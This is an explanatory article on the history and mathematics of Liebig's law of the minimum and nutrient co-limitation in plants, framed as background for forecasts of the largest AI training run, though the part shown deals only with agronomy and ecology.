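# Liebig's law of the minimum, co-limitation, and what they imply for estimates of the largest AI training run

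## Where the law of the minimum came from and what it says

The law of the minimum is a principle of plant nutrition that German agronomists developed in the first half of the nineteenth century. Under the law, plant growth depends only on whichever necessary input is scarcest relative to need, so adding any other input has no effect. Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) use the same reasoning to estimate the largest possible training run, the single continuous computation in which developers fit an AI model to data. For each input that a run needs, such as electric power or chips, forecasters estimate the largest run that the input would allow by a given date, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer). They then take the lowest of these ceilings as the limit, as the research organisation Epoch AI did in 2024. This step is sound only if the inputs to a training run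 combine as nutrients do under the law. Agronomists and ecologists have tested the law on crops, algae, lakes and oceans.

### Sprengel's case against the humus theory

Around 1800, the usual explanation of how plants feed was the humus theory. It held that plants lived on extracts of humus, the dark organic matter that decaying plants and dung leave in the soil. These extracts were simple compounds of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which plants rebuilt into tissue. Plants also contain silicon and potassium, and the theory's supporters believed that a vital force let plants make these from the other four elements. Farmers knew that salts and lime could help a crop, but according to the theory these helped only by speeding the decay of humus and bringing more of it into solution. Albrecht Thaer (1752–1828), one of the best-known agronomists in Germany, taught that humus was the only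 thing in the soil, apart from water, that fed plants, as Georg Schwedt recounts in his commentary to the 2025 edition of Liebig's *Organic Chemistry in its Application to Agriculture and Physiology*.

A law of the minimum is incompatible with such a theory. If a plant can make its own potassium, potassium cannot run short, and a soil with plenty of humus lacks nothing. The law applies only if a plant must obtain each of several separate substances from outside.

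Carl Sprengel (1787–1859), who had entered Thaer's academy at fifteen, supplied the list. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) is the fullest account of his work in English. Sprengel managed large estates for years before he enrolled at the University of Göttingen in 1821 to study the natural sciences. In an 1826 article, he analysed water extracts of humus from several soils and found nitrates, sulfates, chlorides and phosphates. He had already found salts in plant ash, and the Swiss naturalist Nicolas-Théodore de Saussure had shown in 1804 that roots take up salts from the soil. Sprengel concluded that the salts in the extracts were the real nutrients, and that humus fed plants because it carried these minerals.

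Two years later Sprengel published a much longer study of topsoils and subsoils, in which he named 20 elements as plant nutrients, including nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. He stated the law there while discussing why common salt, which farmers had begun to spread on their fields, helped in some places and not in others. Where it failed, he suggested, the soil might already hold enough salt or might lack another substance that the crop needed. More generally, he wrote that a plant that needs 12 substances "will not grow if any one of these is missing", and that it will always grow poorly when one of them is available in a smaller amount than the plant's nature requires.

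Sprengel thus measured scarcity against the plant's requirement, not in absolute amounts, and he saw that a fertiliser can fail because something else is lacking. He did not say how much a given addition would increase growth, or that only one substance can hold a plant back at a time. His sentence is equally true of a plant that lacks two things and would grow somewhat better with more of either. He based it on many chemical analyses and long experience of farming, as he began field trials of his own only after moving to Braunschweig in 1831.

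### Liebig's books of 1840, 1855 and 1862

Justus von Liebig (1803–1873), whose name the law usually bears, came to agriculture from organic chemistry. By the end of the 1830s he had nearly 300 publications and an international reputation, but he published nothing of his own on agricultural chemistry until 1840, when he published *Organic Chemistry in its Applications to Agriculture and Physiology*, a report requested by the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Many accounts trace the law to this book. Kormondy (1965) reprints passages from it in *Readings in Ecology* and credits Liebig with showing there how a minimal supply of minerals limits plant growth, and Schwedt lists the law among the book's main theses. But Van der Ploeg and colleagues report that neither the first edition nor the several that followed it discusses the law specifically. Their claim is better documented,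 because they give editions and page numbers for the places where the law does appear, while Schwedt takes his list of theses from the booklet of a 1999 exhibition. The 1840 book does argue that crops remove minerals from the soil and that manure has to replace them, and a reader who already knows the law can easily see it in that argument.

Liebig first treated the law specifically in 1855, in a polemical book. John Bennet Lawes, who owned the farm at Rothamsted in England, had run fertiliser experiments there for years and concluded that the results contradicted Liebig's principles. Liebig replied that they proved the reverse. Before turning to Lawes's data, he set out his own doctrine in fifty numbered propositions, which appeared in English the same year in *Principles of Agricultural Chemistry*. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, he first used the word *minimo* in the German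 edition. Modern textbooks give the law of 1855 in three parts, which make quite different claims. In the English text, those parts are scattered through propositions 41, 44 and 47, so the three-part law is a later selection from a longer list.

According to Proposition 41, soil in which one necessary constituent is absent or deficient is barren for every crop that needs it, even if all the other constituents are present. The soil bears rich crops once the farmer supplies the right amount of that constituent in a form the plant can take up. A crop that thrived without the constituent, or on a substitute for it, would refute the proposition.

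In proposition 44 Liebig goes much further and claims that, under equal atmospheric conditions, crops are in direct proportion to the minerals supplied in the manure, so doubling the minerals should double the harvest. This can be false even if proposition 41 is true, because a crop might be unable to grow without phosphate and still gain less from each additional sack of it.

According to Proposition 47, adding more of the same minerals to a soil already rich in them cannot increase the harvest. The claim that harvests rise in proportion to the minerals must therefore apply only to soils with less of them. Together, the two claims describe a yield that rises in a straight line as minerals increase, then abruptly goes flat.

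Other propositions on the list fit the law less neatly. Proposition 45 is the counterpart of 44: with equal soil conditions, crops are in proportion to their "atmospheric" food, by which Liebig meant carbonic acid (carbon dioxide) and ammonia. If both propositions held over the same range, a harvest could double with the minerals and double again with the ammonia, so it would depend on the product of the two inputs and not on the scarcer one. They agree with the law of the minimum only if each holds where its own group of inputs is scarce. In proposition 40, Liebig writes that the want of one constituent makes the others ineffectual "or diminishes their efficacy". If a shortage of phosphate makes nitrogen ineffectual, adding nitrogen does nothing, as the law requires. If the shortage only diminishes nitrogen's efficacy, adding nitrogen still does some good.

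Liebig stated the law clearly in 1862, in the second volume of the seventh edition of his 1840 book. He wrote that every field contains one or several nutrients at a maximum and one or several at a minimum, and that those at a minimum govern the crops. Where lime is at the minimum, increasing the potash or phosphoric acid a hundredfold will not raise the harvest, but adding lime will. He was trying to explain trials on five farms in Saxony, in which the same quantity of farmyard manure had raised the cereal harvest three times as much at Cunnersdorf as at Oberbobritzsch. He argued that manure is a mixture, and that only the ingredients a field is short of have an effect there.

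The answer is plausible, but these trials could not test it. Liebig had no independent measure of what each field lacked. He inferred the deficiency from the harvests, which he trusted above chemical analysis of the soil, and then used the deficiency to explain the harvests. He also says in the book of 1855 that a failed experiment can never count against an established natural law, because it only shows that some necessary condition was missing. By that reasoning, no fertiliser trial could count against the law of the minimum, since a field that does not respond to phosphate must be short of something else. His phrase "one or several" allows for more than one nutrient at the minimum, but many later summaries of the law leave it out.

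### The dispute over priority

Sprengel lived to see all but the last of these books, and he complained for years that Liebig had taken parts of the 1840 work from him without acknowledgement. Liebig ignored him, according to a 1950 study by the German historian Günter Wendt, on which van der Ploeg and colleagues rely. Liebig almost certainly knew of Sprengel. Sprengel's 1826 article appeared in a journal edited by Liebig's doctoral supervisor, in a year when Liebig also published there, and in 1835 Liebig printed a contribution by Sprengel on the minerals in wood in the journal he edited. This doesn't prove that Liebig had read the 1828 page on which Sprengel stated the law, but it makes independent discovery harder to believe.

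The theory of mineral nutrition won acceptance under Liebig's name because he was famous and combative, and because he wrote at a time when people in Europe and America feared worn-out soils and famine. His 1840 book had gone through more than 20 editions and reprints by 1848. Wendt concluded that Sprengel founded the doctrine of mineral nutrition and that Liebig fought for its acceptance. In 1955 the association of German agricultural research stations recognized both men by creating a Sprengel-Liebig Medal, and in 1999 van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham proposed that agronomists speak of the "Sprengel-Liebig Law of the Minimum". They write as Sprengel's advocates (Böhm is one of his biographers), but their case on the dates is strong, because Sprengel stated the law 27 years before Liebig first discussed it specifically. "Liebig's law" is still the common name.

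### The barrel and its assumptions

Most people learn the law from a picture of a wooden barrel with staves of unequal length. Each stave represents one nutrient, and its length represents the supply of that nutrient relative to what the plant needs. The barrel can hold water only up to the top of the shortest stave, so lengthening any other stave doesn't let it hold more. A 1912 American soils textbook printed the picture and credited it to a Dr Dobenecks.

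Suppose a crop needs 20 grams of nitrogen and 3 grams of phosphorus for every kilogram it grows, and a plot offers 100 grams of nitrogen and 30 grams of phosphorus. The nitrogen is enough for 5 kilograms of growth and the phosphorus for 10, so the crop stops at 5 kilograms. Nitrogen is the short stave, even though the plot holds more than three times as much nitrogen as phosphorus. Adding phosphorus alone would not increase growth, but another 100 grams of nitrogen would double the crop to 10 kilograms. At that point the staves are level, and the crop can grow further only if both nutrients are added.

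This arithmetic assumes that the crop needs 20 grams of nitrogen per kilogram whether nitrogen is plentiful or scarce. If the crop could manage on 16 grams when nitrogen was scarce, the same plot would yield 6.25 kilograms, as if the short stave had grown. The picture also rules out substitution, because a longer phosphorus stave can't make up for a short nitrogen stave. Liebig was less strict, and allowed in Proposition 20 that in some kinds of plant lime and magnesia can partly replace the alkalis, and vice versa.

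Finally, the barrel has only one limit at a time, the shortest stave, unless there is a tie, so the person repairing it always knows which stave to lengthen next. For this to be true of a plant, the supply of each nutrient must also be independent of the others, and Liebig's own chemistry again contradicts this. Propositions 13 to 15 describe how decaying manure gives off carbonic acid and ammonia salts, which dissolve soil minerals that water alone would not. Adding organic matter therefore increases the supply of several nutrients at once, including some that the soil already contained.

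### From amounts to rates

Liebig's law is mainly about amounts, such as how much potash a field holds and how large a harvest that potash can support. Blackman (1905), in *Optima and Limiting Factors*, applied the idea to rates. He argued that when several separate factors affect the speed of a process, the slowest factor limits it, and only an increase in that factor will speed the process up. This extended the idea to conditions such as warmth, which a crop does not use up as it does potash. A leaf needs both warmth and carbon dioxide to make sugar, and on a cold morning warmth may limit how fast it does so.

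A crop's growth rate and its final size can be limited by different things. Weak light may slow growth every day of the season, while the size of the harvest depends on a stock of phosphate that runs out in August. Liebig had seen part of this, since he repeatedly adds the words "in a given time" to his propositions, but he did not separate limits on rate from limits on final size.

Blackman's title also contains the term "limiting factor", which later researchers adopted. A limiting factor is an input whose increase, with everything else held fixed, raises growth. This definition leaves open how many a plant can have at once, but the law of the minimum allows only one, or none if inputs tie for the minimum. Under co-limitation, the rival possibility, two inputs limit growth together. Either each raises growth when added alone, or neither does until the experimenter adds both.

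Telling these cases apart requires a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of treatments. For two nutrients this means four sets of plots, which receive neither nutrient, only the first, only the second, or both. In proposition 41, Liebig instead advises farmers to try mineral manures one by one. He reasons that if phosphate of lime alone increases the crop, then only phosphate was lacking, since otherwise it would have had no effect. This inference assumes the law is true. If nitrogen alone would also have increased the crop, the phosphate trial would give the same result, and a farmer who stopped there would not discover the second limiting factor.

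## How the minimum rule and its rivals differ in theory

A factorial experiment can test the law of the minimum only if the law and its rivals predict different harvests. Liebig's wording is too loose to yield exact predictions, so agronomists replaced it with response functions, which are formulas that calculate growth from the amounts of the inputs. These formulas differ mainly in what they predict when a farmer adds more of an input that is not the scarcest.

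### The minimum with a plateau

The simplest modern version of the law is a straight line that ends in a plateau. Nijland, Schouls and Goudriaan (2008), in *Integrating the production functions of Liebig, Michaelis–Menten, Mitscherlich and Liebscher*, use this form for nitrogen and phosphorus:

growth = min(A, N/n, P/p)

"Min" means the smallest of the three quantities in the brackets. Growth is in grams of dry plant matter per square metre per day, and A is the highest growth rate the climate permits. N and P are the grams of nitrogen and phosphorus that reach each square metre per day, while n and p are the grams of each nutrient in one gram of dry matter. N/n is the growth the nitrogen could support if nothing else were short, and P/p is the same for phosphorus.

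Under the minimum rule, adding more of an input increases growth only if that input is the limiting one. Nijland and colleagues set A at about 20 grams, n at 0.02 and p at 0.002. A phosphorus supply of 0.03 grams then supports 15 grams of growth. Extra nitrogen adds 50 grams of growth per gram until the nitrogen supply reaches 0.3 grams, and nothing after that. Extra phosphorus has no effect until that point, after which it raises the plateau to at most 20 grams, where the climate becomes the limit.

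For a trial with one fertiliser, agronomists use a version of the same formula that starts from the yield of the unfertilised crop. Dhanoa, Sanderson and colleagues, in *Overview and Application of the Mitscherlich Equation and its Extensions*, write it as y = y₀ + mx up to a certain dose and y = A beyond it. Here y is the yield, x is the fertiliser applied, y₀ is the yield with no fertiliser, m is the extra yield per unit of fertiliser, and A is now the highest yield.

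Real yields seldom level off so abruptly, but this is weak evidence against the law. As Nijland and colleagues point out, the climatic maximum changes with the weather, so nitrogen may limit a crop on a clear day and light on a cloudy one. The season's total yield then levels off gradually even if the minimum rule holds every day. The shape of the response to one nutrient therefore can't show which formula is right. The rival formulas differ more clearly when two nutrients vary.

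### Mitscherlich's curve and Baule's product

The German soil scientist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich (1874–1956) replaced the straight line with a curve in 1909, in an article whose title names both the law of the minimum and the law of diminishing returns. MDWiki's *Alexander Mitscherlich (chemist)* instead credits this work to the chemist Alexander Mitscherlich, who patented an early version of the sulfite process for pulping wood in 1882. However, the article appeared under the initials E. A., and Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Some pioneers in plant mineral nutrition* also attributes the law to the soil scientist, but dates it to 1924.

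Mitscherlich assumed that the extra yield from a small addition of a nutrient is proportional to the gap between the present yield and the highest attainable one. Dhanoa and colleagues write this as

dy/dx = c(A − y)

where dy/dx is the extra yield per unit of nutrient and c is a constant that measures how efficiently the crop uses the nutrient. The solution is

y = A(1 − e^(−c(x + d)))

where e is about 2.718 and d is the nutrient already in the soil, measured as an equivalent dose of fertiliser. Baule, who worked with Mitscherlich, made the curve easier to use by dividing it into doses. One Baule unit of a nutrient takes the yield to 50% of the maximum, a second takes it to 75%, and a third to 87.5%, because each unit closes half of the remaining gap. The size of the unit is 0.69/c.

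Rubio, Zhu and Lynch (2003), in *A critical test of the two prevailing theories of plant response*, see no great conflict between Liebig and Mitscherlich. They argue that Liebig wrote about plants that are short of something, and Mitscherlich mainly about the most a plant can attain. This is fair for a single nutrient. A crop could follow Mitscherlich's curve for its scarcest nutrient and not respond to the others, and Paris proposed such a hybrid formula in 1992.

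For several nutrients, though, Mitscherlich did contradict the law. Dhanoa and colleagues summarise what he called the law of physiological relationships: any single factor can increase the yield, even when it is not at the minimum, as long as it is below its optimum. In 1918 Baule expressed this idea as a formula, which multiplies one Mitscherlich curve by another:

y = A(1 − e^(−c₁x₁))(1 − e^(−c₂x₂))

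Here x₁ and x₂ are the total amounts of the two nutrients from soil and fertiliser, and c₁ and c₂ are their efficiency constants. Dhanoa and colleagues consider a soil with 2 Baule units of nitrogen and 3 of phosphorus. Nitrogen alone would limit yield to 75% of its maximum and phosphorus alone to 87.5%, so the formula predicts a yield of 75% × 87.5%, or about 66% of the maximum.

Nitrogen is the scarcer nutrient here, and another unit of it would raise the yield to 77%. Another unit of phosphorus instead would raise the yield to 70%. If the crop had the same two curves but followed the minimum rule, its yield would start at 75%, and the extra phosphorus would add nothing. Under Baule's formula, more of a nutrient that is not the scarcest always adds something, although the gain shrinks towards zero as that nutrient becomes abundant.

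The two rules also differ when a farmer increases both nutrients together. When both are very scarce, each of Baule's curves is close to a straight line through zero, so doubling both nutrients roughly quadruples the yield. Under the minimum rule, doubling both only doubles the yield.

### The plain product of factors

The plant scientist Arthur Wallace kept the multiplication and dropped the curves. His "law of the maximum" gives each of about 70 growth factors a score from 0, which means no growth, to 1, which means no shortage. Growth is the product of the scores:

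growth = G × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …

where G is the growth of a crop that lacks nothing and f₁, f₂ and so on are the scores. If three factors score 0.9 and the rest score 1, the crop reaches 73% of G, whereas the minimum would give 90%. Small shortages add up quickly under this rule. A crop that scored 0.99 on all 70 factors would reach slightly less than half of G.

Raising any score by a tenth of its current value raises growth by a tenth, whether or not the factor is the scarcest. The scarcest factor still matters most in practice because it has the most room for improvement. Raising a score from 0.5 to 1 doubles growth, while raising one from 0.9 to 1 adds 11%.

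Wallace also recognised what he called Liebig-type stresses, in which a crop responds little to anything else until the farmer corrects the worst deficiency.

All product formulas share a property that makes them easy to test. In Schneeberger (2010), in *Mitscherlich's Law*, it takes the form of an equation for a crop that receives two fertilisers:

yield with both = (yield with the first alone × yield with the second alone) / yield with neither

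The equation holds because each fertiliser multiplies the yield by the same number whatever the supply of the other. If nitrogen doubles the yield of an unfertilised plot, it must also double the yield of a plot that has received phosphorus. An experimenter can check this with four harvests, without knowing A, G or any of the constants. Under the minimum rule, by contrast, the effect of nitrogen depends on the phosphorus supply.

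### Formulas between the minimum and the product

Growth can depend on every nutrient without being a product. Many models start from the Michaelis–Menten formula, which chemists developed for reaction rates:

growth = A × N/(K + N)

Here N is the nitrogen dissolved in the soil, not the daily supply, and K is the concentration at which growth reaches half of A. Greenwood and colleagues extended the formula to two nutrients in 1971. Nijland and colleagues write their version with reciprocals:

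1/growth = 1/A + 1/(aN) + 1/(bP)

The constants a and b give the growth per unit of nitrogen or phosphorus when that nutrient is very scarce. Adding either nutrient makes its own term smaller and so always increases growth, but only slightly if the other term is much larger.

Suppose A is so large that its term can be ignored, aN is 10 and bP is 100. Growth is then 9.1. Doubling the nitrogen raises it by 83% and doubling the phosphorus raises it by only 5%, so the formula behaves much like the minimum rule. If bP is only 12, doubling the nitrogen raises growth by 38% and doubling the phosphorus raises it by 29%. The formula therefore departs most from the minimum rule when the two nutrients are almost equally scarce. *Nutrient colimitation is a quantitative, dynamic property of microbial populations* similarly treats limitation in microbes as a continuum instead of a choice between one limiting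 nutrient and two.

In 1895 the German agronomist Georg Liebscher proposed a rule between the two extremes, the law of the optimum. It holds that the scarcest input contributes more to the harvest the closer the other inputs are to their best levels, so adding one of the others helps by making the scarcest one more effective. This agrees with Liebig's remark in proposition 40 that the lack of one constituent "diminishes" the efficacy of the rest, but not with the strict minimum rule.

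Nijland and colleagues fit these rules into one family by adding a fourth term, 1/(kNP), to the reciprocal formula. When the constant k is very large, the term vanishes and leaves Greenwood's version. When k equals ab/A, the formula becomes the product of two Michaelis–Menten curves. Nijland and colleagues place Liebscher's law between these forms and the minimum rule.

They also show how the sharp corner of the minimum can arise from a smooth curve. Their model follows nitrogen as it enters the soil and then either enters the crop or escapes. For one nutrient, the result is

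y²/(1 + 1/φ) − y(1 + x) + x = 0

where y is now growth as a fraction of A, x is the nitrogen supply on a scale that puts Liebig's corner at 1, and φ is the largest possible ratio of uptake to loss. If almost nothing escapes, φ is very large, and growth rises in a straight line to x = 1 and then stops. If the crop takes up at most nine grams for every gram lost, growth at that point is only 76% of the maximum. If most of the nitrogen escapes, growth there falls towards 50%. The same roots can therefore produce Liebig's corner in one field and a gentle curve in another, depending on how much nitrogen each field loses.

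Cell chemistry gives little reason to expect either the strict minimum or the exact product. Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, start from the law of mass action, which relates a reaction's speed to the concentrations of the reacting substances. They conclude that the minimum is a crude approximation of that law and less accurate than two smoother formulas. They add that, in models that calculate growth directly from uptake, the minimum wrongly fixes the proportions of elements in the organism.

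The product has a similar weakness, because it implies that a carbon shortage leaves the half-saturation constant for nitrogen (K in the Michaelis–Menten formula) unchanged. In the cells simulated in *Modelling microbial communities using biochemical resource allocation analysis*, a carbon shortage changed both this constant and the maximum growth rate, because the cells redistributed their proteins. The paper therefore concludes that a strict product is highly implausible for cyanobacteria, although it cites no growth experiments that test this directly.

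None of the formulas so far lets a nutrient do harm. Inkson found in 1964 that too much nitrogen or potassium could reduce yields, and used a quadratic formula instead, which Dhanoa and colleagues give as

y = a₀ + a₁(x + B) + a₂(x + B)²

where B is the nutrient already in the soil and a₀, a₁ and a₂ are constants fitted to the data. If a₂ is negative, the yield rises to a peak and then falls. For two nutrients, agronomists usually add matching terms for the second and a term that multiplies the two. An extra unit of the less scarce nutrient can then raise or lower the yield, depending on the constants and the doses.

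### Response types and the interaction index

Many factorial experiments test only one dose of each nutrient, which is too few to trace a curve, and so report just four results. Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, use these four results to sort experiments into types:

- Single limitation: one nutrient raises growth when added alone, and adding the other to it gains nothing more.
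- Serial limitation: one nutrient raises growth when added alone, and the other raises it further, but only after the experimenter has added the first.
- Simultaneous co-limitation: neither nutrient has an effect alone, but the two together raise growth.
- Independent co-limitation: each nutrient raises growth when added alone. The gain from both may be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

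Other experiments show no response or reduced growth. Harpole and colleagues count only the simultaneous and independent types as strict co-limitation.

They also calculate an interaction index, which compares the gain from both nutrients with the sum of the separate gains:

index = (both + neither − nitrogen alone − phosphorus alone) / neither

An index above zero means synergy, zero means the gains add up, and a negative index means the two together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. The index is calculated from the harvests themselves rather than their logarithms, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition and would make a product look like a sum.

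*Effects of nutrient antagonism and synergism on fertilizer use efficiency* (Rietra, Heinen and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a 1981 pot experiment on wheat that shows how the type of co-limitation and the index can diverge. The shoots weighed 12 grams with neither magnesium nor zinc, 19 with magnesium, 21 with zinc and 22 with both. Each nutrient raised growth on its own, so this is independent co-limitation, but the index is −0.5, so a test for synergy would not have detected it.

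Papers define "independent co-limitation" differently. *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus*, a study of an alga, applies the label to both a product of two nutrient terms and Liebig's minimum. By the definition of Harpole and colleagues, the minimum is incompatible with independent co-limitation.

### What the strict minimum predicts in the four cells

Suppose a plant's growth follows the minimum rule exactly. Its nitrogen can support 10 units of growth and its phosphorus 12. The experimenter's dose of each nutrient can support 20 more units.

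With nothing added, the nitrogen supports 10 units of growth and the phosphorus 12, so the plant grows to 10. With nitrogen alone added, the nitrogen supports 30 units, but growth stops at 12 because the phosphorus runs short. With phosphorus alone added, growth stays at 10. With both added, the nitrogen supports 30 units and the phosphorus 32, so the plant grows to 30, a gain of 20 units, compared with 2 from nitrogen alone and none from phosphorus alone. The index is (30 + 10 − 12 − 10)/10, or 1.8.

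This large synergy occurs in a plant that has only one limiting factor at any moment. The plant runs short of phosphorus soon after it receives nitrogen, so most of the nitrogen is useless until phosphorus arrives. Synergy therefore can't refute the law of the minimum. Harpole and colleagues likewise say that synergy is not enough to tell serial limitation from true co-limitation.

With different starting supplies, the same rule produces other response types. The table compares three plants whose growth follows the minimum rule with one whose growth follows a product rule. All four grow to 10 units with nothing added and to 30 with both nutrients added.

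| Rule and starting supplies | Neither | Nitrogen alone | Phosphorus alone | Both | Index | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: nitrogen for 10, phosphorus for 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | Single limitation |
| Minimum: nitrogen for 10, phosphorus for 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 30 | 1.8 | Serial limitation |
| Minimum: nitrogen for 10, phosphorus for 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
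| Product: nitrogen score 1/2, phosphorus score 2/3 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 0.5 | Independent co-limitation |

The size of the dose also matters. If each dose supported only 2 more units, the 10-and-12 plant would grow to 12 with either nitrogen alone or both nutrients, so the experimenter would report single limitation.

The strict minimum rule cannot produce independent co-limitation, in which each nutrient increases growth when added alone, whatever the supplies or doses. If nitrogen is scarcer than phosphorus, adding phosphorus alone doesn't change growth, and vice versa. If they are equally scarce, adding either one alone has no effect because the other still limits growth. A clear response to each nutrient added alone therefore refutes the law for a single uniform plant.

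The plants must be uniform because a field or lake may contain some that lack nitrogen and others that lack phosphorus, and their total growth then responds to both. Each treatment must also supply only the intended nutrient. Rietra and colleagues give the example of legumes, which get nitrogen from bacteria in their roots. Molybdenum helps these bacteria supply nitrogen, so a legume that lacks only nitrogen can respond to either nutrient, because both treatments correct the same shortage.

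### How a product compares

The product plant in the table grows 30 units when neither nutrient is short. Nitrogen scores 1/2 and phosphorus 2/3, so growth starts at 30 × 1/2 × 2/3, or 10. Correcting nitrogen alone doubles growth to 20, correcting phosphorus alone multiplies it by 1.5 to 15, and correcting both triples it to 30. The plant responds to each nutrient alone, which the strict minimum rule does not allow, but its index is only 0.5, compared with 1.8 for the 10-and-12 plant.

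This holds for other scores too. By Schneeberger's equation, any product that starts at 10 and ends at 30 must have two single-nutrient results that multiply to 300. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at about 17.3 each, which gives the product its highest possible index, about 0.54. The minimum can reach 2.0 with the same end points. A very strong synergy is therefore evidence against the product, while the minimum can easily account for it.

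Researchers also disagree about what counts as no interaction. Harpole and colleagues expect the separate gains to add, so for them the product plant shows synergy. Rietra and colleagues, like Wallace, expect the separate effects to multiply, so they class the same plant as "zero-interaction". The 10-and-12 plant shows synergy on either measure. Multiplying its separate effects gives 1.2 times the starting growth, but both nutrients together give 3 times. Rietra and colleagues use Wallace's term "Liebig-synergism" for cases in which a nutrient does nothing alone because another is limiting, but growth rises once the crop receives both.

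### Equal scarcity and the limits of a four-cell test

The table also shows simultaneous co-limitation in a plant that obeys the minimum, because its nitrogen and phosphorus are equally scarce. If a fertiliser supplied both in the proportions the plant needs, the pair would act as a single limiting input. Harpole and colleagues therefore accept that simultaneous co-limitation can count as a special case of the law, but say that it doesn't fit the conventional definition. It does fit Liebig's 1862 wording, which allows for "one or several" nutrients at the minimum.

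The minimum rule divides a graph of nitrogen supply against phosphorus supply into two regions, one where nitrogen limits plant growth and one where phosphorus does. Plants limited equally by both lie on the line between them. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (2009) likewise describes growth limited by two nutrients as a transition between two regimes, each with a single limiting factor. If supplies varied at random, hardly any plant would lie exactly on the line. Frequent simultaneous co-limitation would therefore need an explanation, such as a process that brings supply and need into balance.

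Measurement error widens the line into a band. Harpole and colleagues count a response only if growth exceeds the untreated control's by at least 38.5%, a threshold they chose because it best matched the results of ordinary significance tests. The 10-and-12 plant gains only 20% from nitrogen alone, so they would score it as responding to neither nutrient alone but strongly to both together, and classify it as simultaneous co-limitation. With large doses, the same would happen to any strict-minimum plant whose phosphorus supports up to 38.5% more growth than its nitrogen.

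The threshold can also hide a real departure from the law. For example, if growth follows a product in which adding nitrogen multiplies it by 6 and adding phosphorus multiplies it by 1.3, the results could be 10 with neither nutrient, 60 with nitrogen, 13 with phosphorus and 78 with both. Both nutrients limit growth here, but the 30% gain from phosphorus alone would fall below the threshold. The experiment would therefore look like serial limitation, which the minimum rule can produce.

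More doses would separate such cases better. Rubio and colleagues compare the law with the multiple limitation hypothesis, under which plants adjust so that every resource limits growth at once. They consider how growth responds to rising doses of nitrogen when a second nutrient is scarce. Under the law, growth stops rising early, at the level the second nutrient can support. Under the rival hypothesis, it keeps rising until the nitrogen dose at which it would stop even if the second nutrient were plentiful. An experiment with five doses of each nutrient can show where growth stops rising, but it needs 25 treatments instead of four.

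## Why growth may come to be limited by several inputs

Under the strict minimum rule, a uniform plant with a fixed supply of each nutrient cannot show independent co-limitation. Outside the laboratory, these conditions often don't hold. A plant short of nitrogen can grow more roots and so change its own supply, and a field or lake may hold plants that lack different nutrients. In either case, growth can respond to several inputs even though the scarcest one limits each plant at each moment.

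### Plants as allocators

*Resource limitation in plants* (Bloom, Chapin and Mooney, 1985) compares plants to firms. A firm with a fixed budget gets the most output by moving money between inputs until the last pound spent on each brings the same return. A plant similarly divides limited resources, mainly the carbon it captures, between leaves and roots. Rubio and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that a plant that lacks one resource should put more effort into acquiring it and less into the others, until all of them limit growth equally. This is the basis of the multiple limitation hypothesis. It requires only that plants with a better split leave more offspring, not that they calculate anything.

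Suppose a plant can spend 12 units of effort a day. Each unit spent on leaves brings in enough carbon for 2 grams of growth, and each unit spent on roots brings in enough nitrogen for 1 gram. If L and R are the units spent on leaves and roots, and growth follows the strict minimum, then

growth = min(2L, R), with L + R = 12

If the plant divides its 12 units evenly between leaves and roots, it gets enough carbon for 12 grams of growth but enough nitrogen for only 6, so it grows 6 grams and half the carbon goes unused. Moving one unit from leaves to roots raises growth to 7 grams, and moving another raises it to 8. The plant now has 4 units in leaves and 8 in roots, which supply exactly enough carbon and nitrogen for 8 grams. If it moved one more unit to the roots, carbon would run short and growth would fall to 6 grams. The best split therefore makes the two nutrients equally scarce.

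Suppose an experimenter enriches the soil so that each unit of roots brings in twice as much nitrogen. At first growth stays at 8 grams, because the plant has no more carbon than before. But the plant now needs fewer roots, and once it has shifted to 6 units of each organ, it grows 12 grams. If the experimenter instead doubles the carbon that each unit of leaves brings in, growth again stays at 8 grams at first and later reaches 9.6 grams.

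| Time of harvest | Neither doubled | Nitrogen doubled | Carbon doubled | Both doubled | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plant adjusts | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| After the plant adjusts | 8 | 12 | 9.6 | 16 | Independent co-limitation |

The type of response depends on how long the experimenter waits. The later result breaks the law of the minimum if the inputs are the carbon in the air and the nitrogen in the soil, but not if they are the carbon and nitrogen the plant has taken up, since growth equals the smaller of those two supplies throughout.

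If a unit of effort brings in enough carbon for a grams of growth or enough nitrogen for b grams, the adjusted plant's growth satisfies

1/growth = 1/(12a) + 1/(12b)

This is Greenwood and colleagues' reciprocal formula without its climate term. Growth can therefore respond smoothly to both inputs when a strict minimum applies inside the plant and the split outside it is flexible.

Bloom and colleagues also allowed for some real substitution. Plants use dissolved substances to hold water in their cells, and a plant short of nitrogen can use sugars for this instead of amino acids, which contain nitrogen. Rubio and colleagues think such substitution is rare among the mineral nutrients, because each has its own functions.

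### Limits on adjustment

In *Plant allocation and the multiple limitation hypothesis*, Gleeson and Tilman (1992) suggest that even a perfectly adjusted plant may respond detectably to very few nutrients. They expect such responses only to resources that are "expensive" to acquire and in high demand. For example, the two-organ plant benefits from richer soil because it can put less of its budget into roots, which had been taking two-thirds of it. A nutrient that took only 1% of the budget could free no more than that, so even an unlimited supply would raise growth by only about 1%, which few experiments could detect.

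Roots also take up many nutrients at once, including nitrogen and phosphorus. If each unit of roots brought in enough phosphorus for 1.5 grams of growth, the plant in the example would have spare phosphorus however it divided its effort, and adding more would not increase its growth. Gleeson and Tilman conclude that a single soil nutrient can limit even a plant that allocates its effort optimally. Rubio and colleagues add that plants need 16 mineral nutrients and have far fewer ways of adjusting. Some adjustments do target one nutrient, though. Harpole and colleagues mention plants that make phosphatase, an enzyme that increases the supply of available phosphorus.

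Adjustment also takes time, and a plant can't grow and shed roots as fast as its water supply can change. Farrior, Tilman and colleagues (2013), in *Resource limitation in a competitive context determines complex plant responses*, point out that on a hot summer day a plant can go from ample water in the morning to severe shortage at midday and back by evening.

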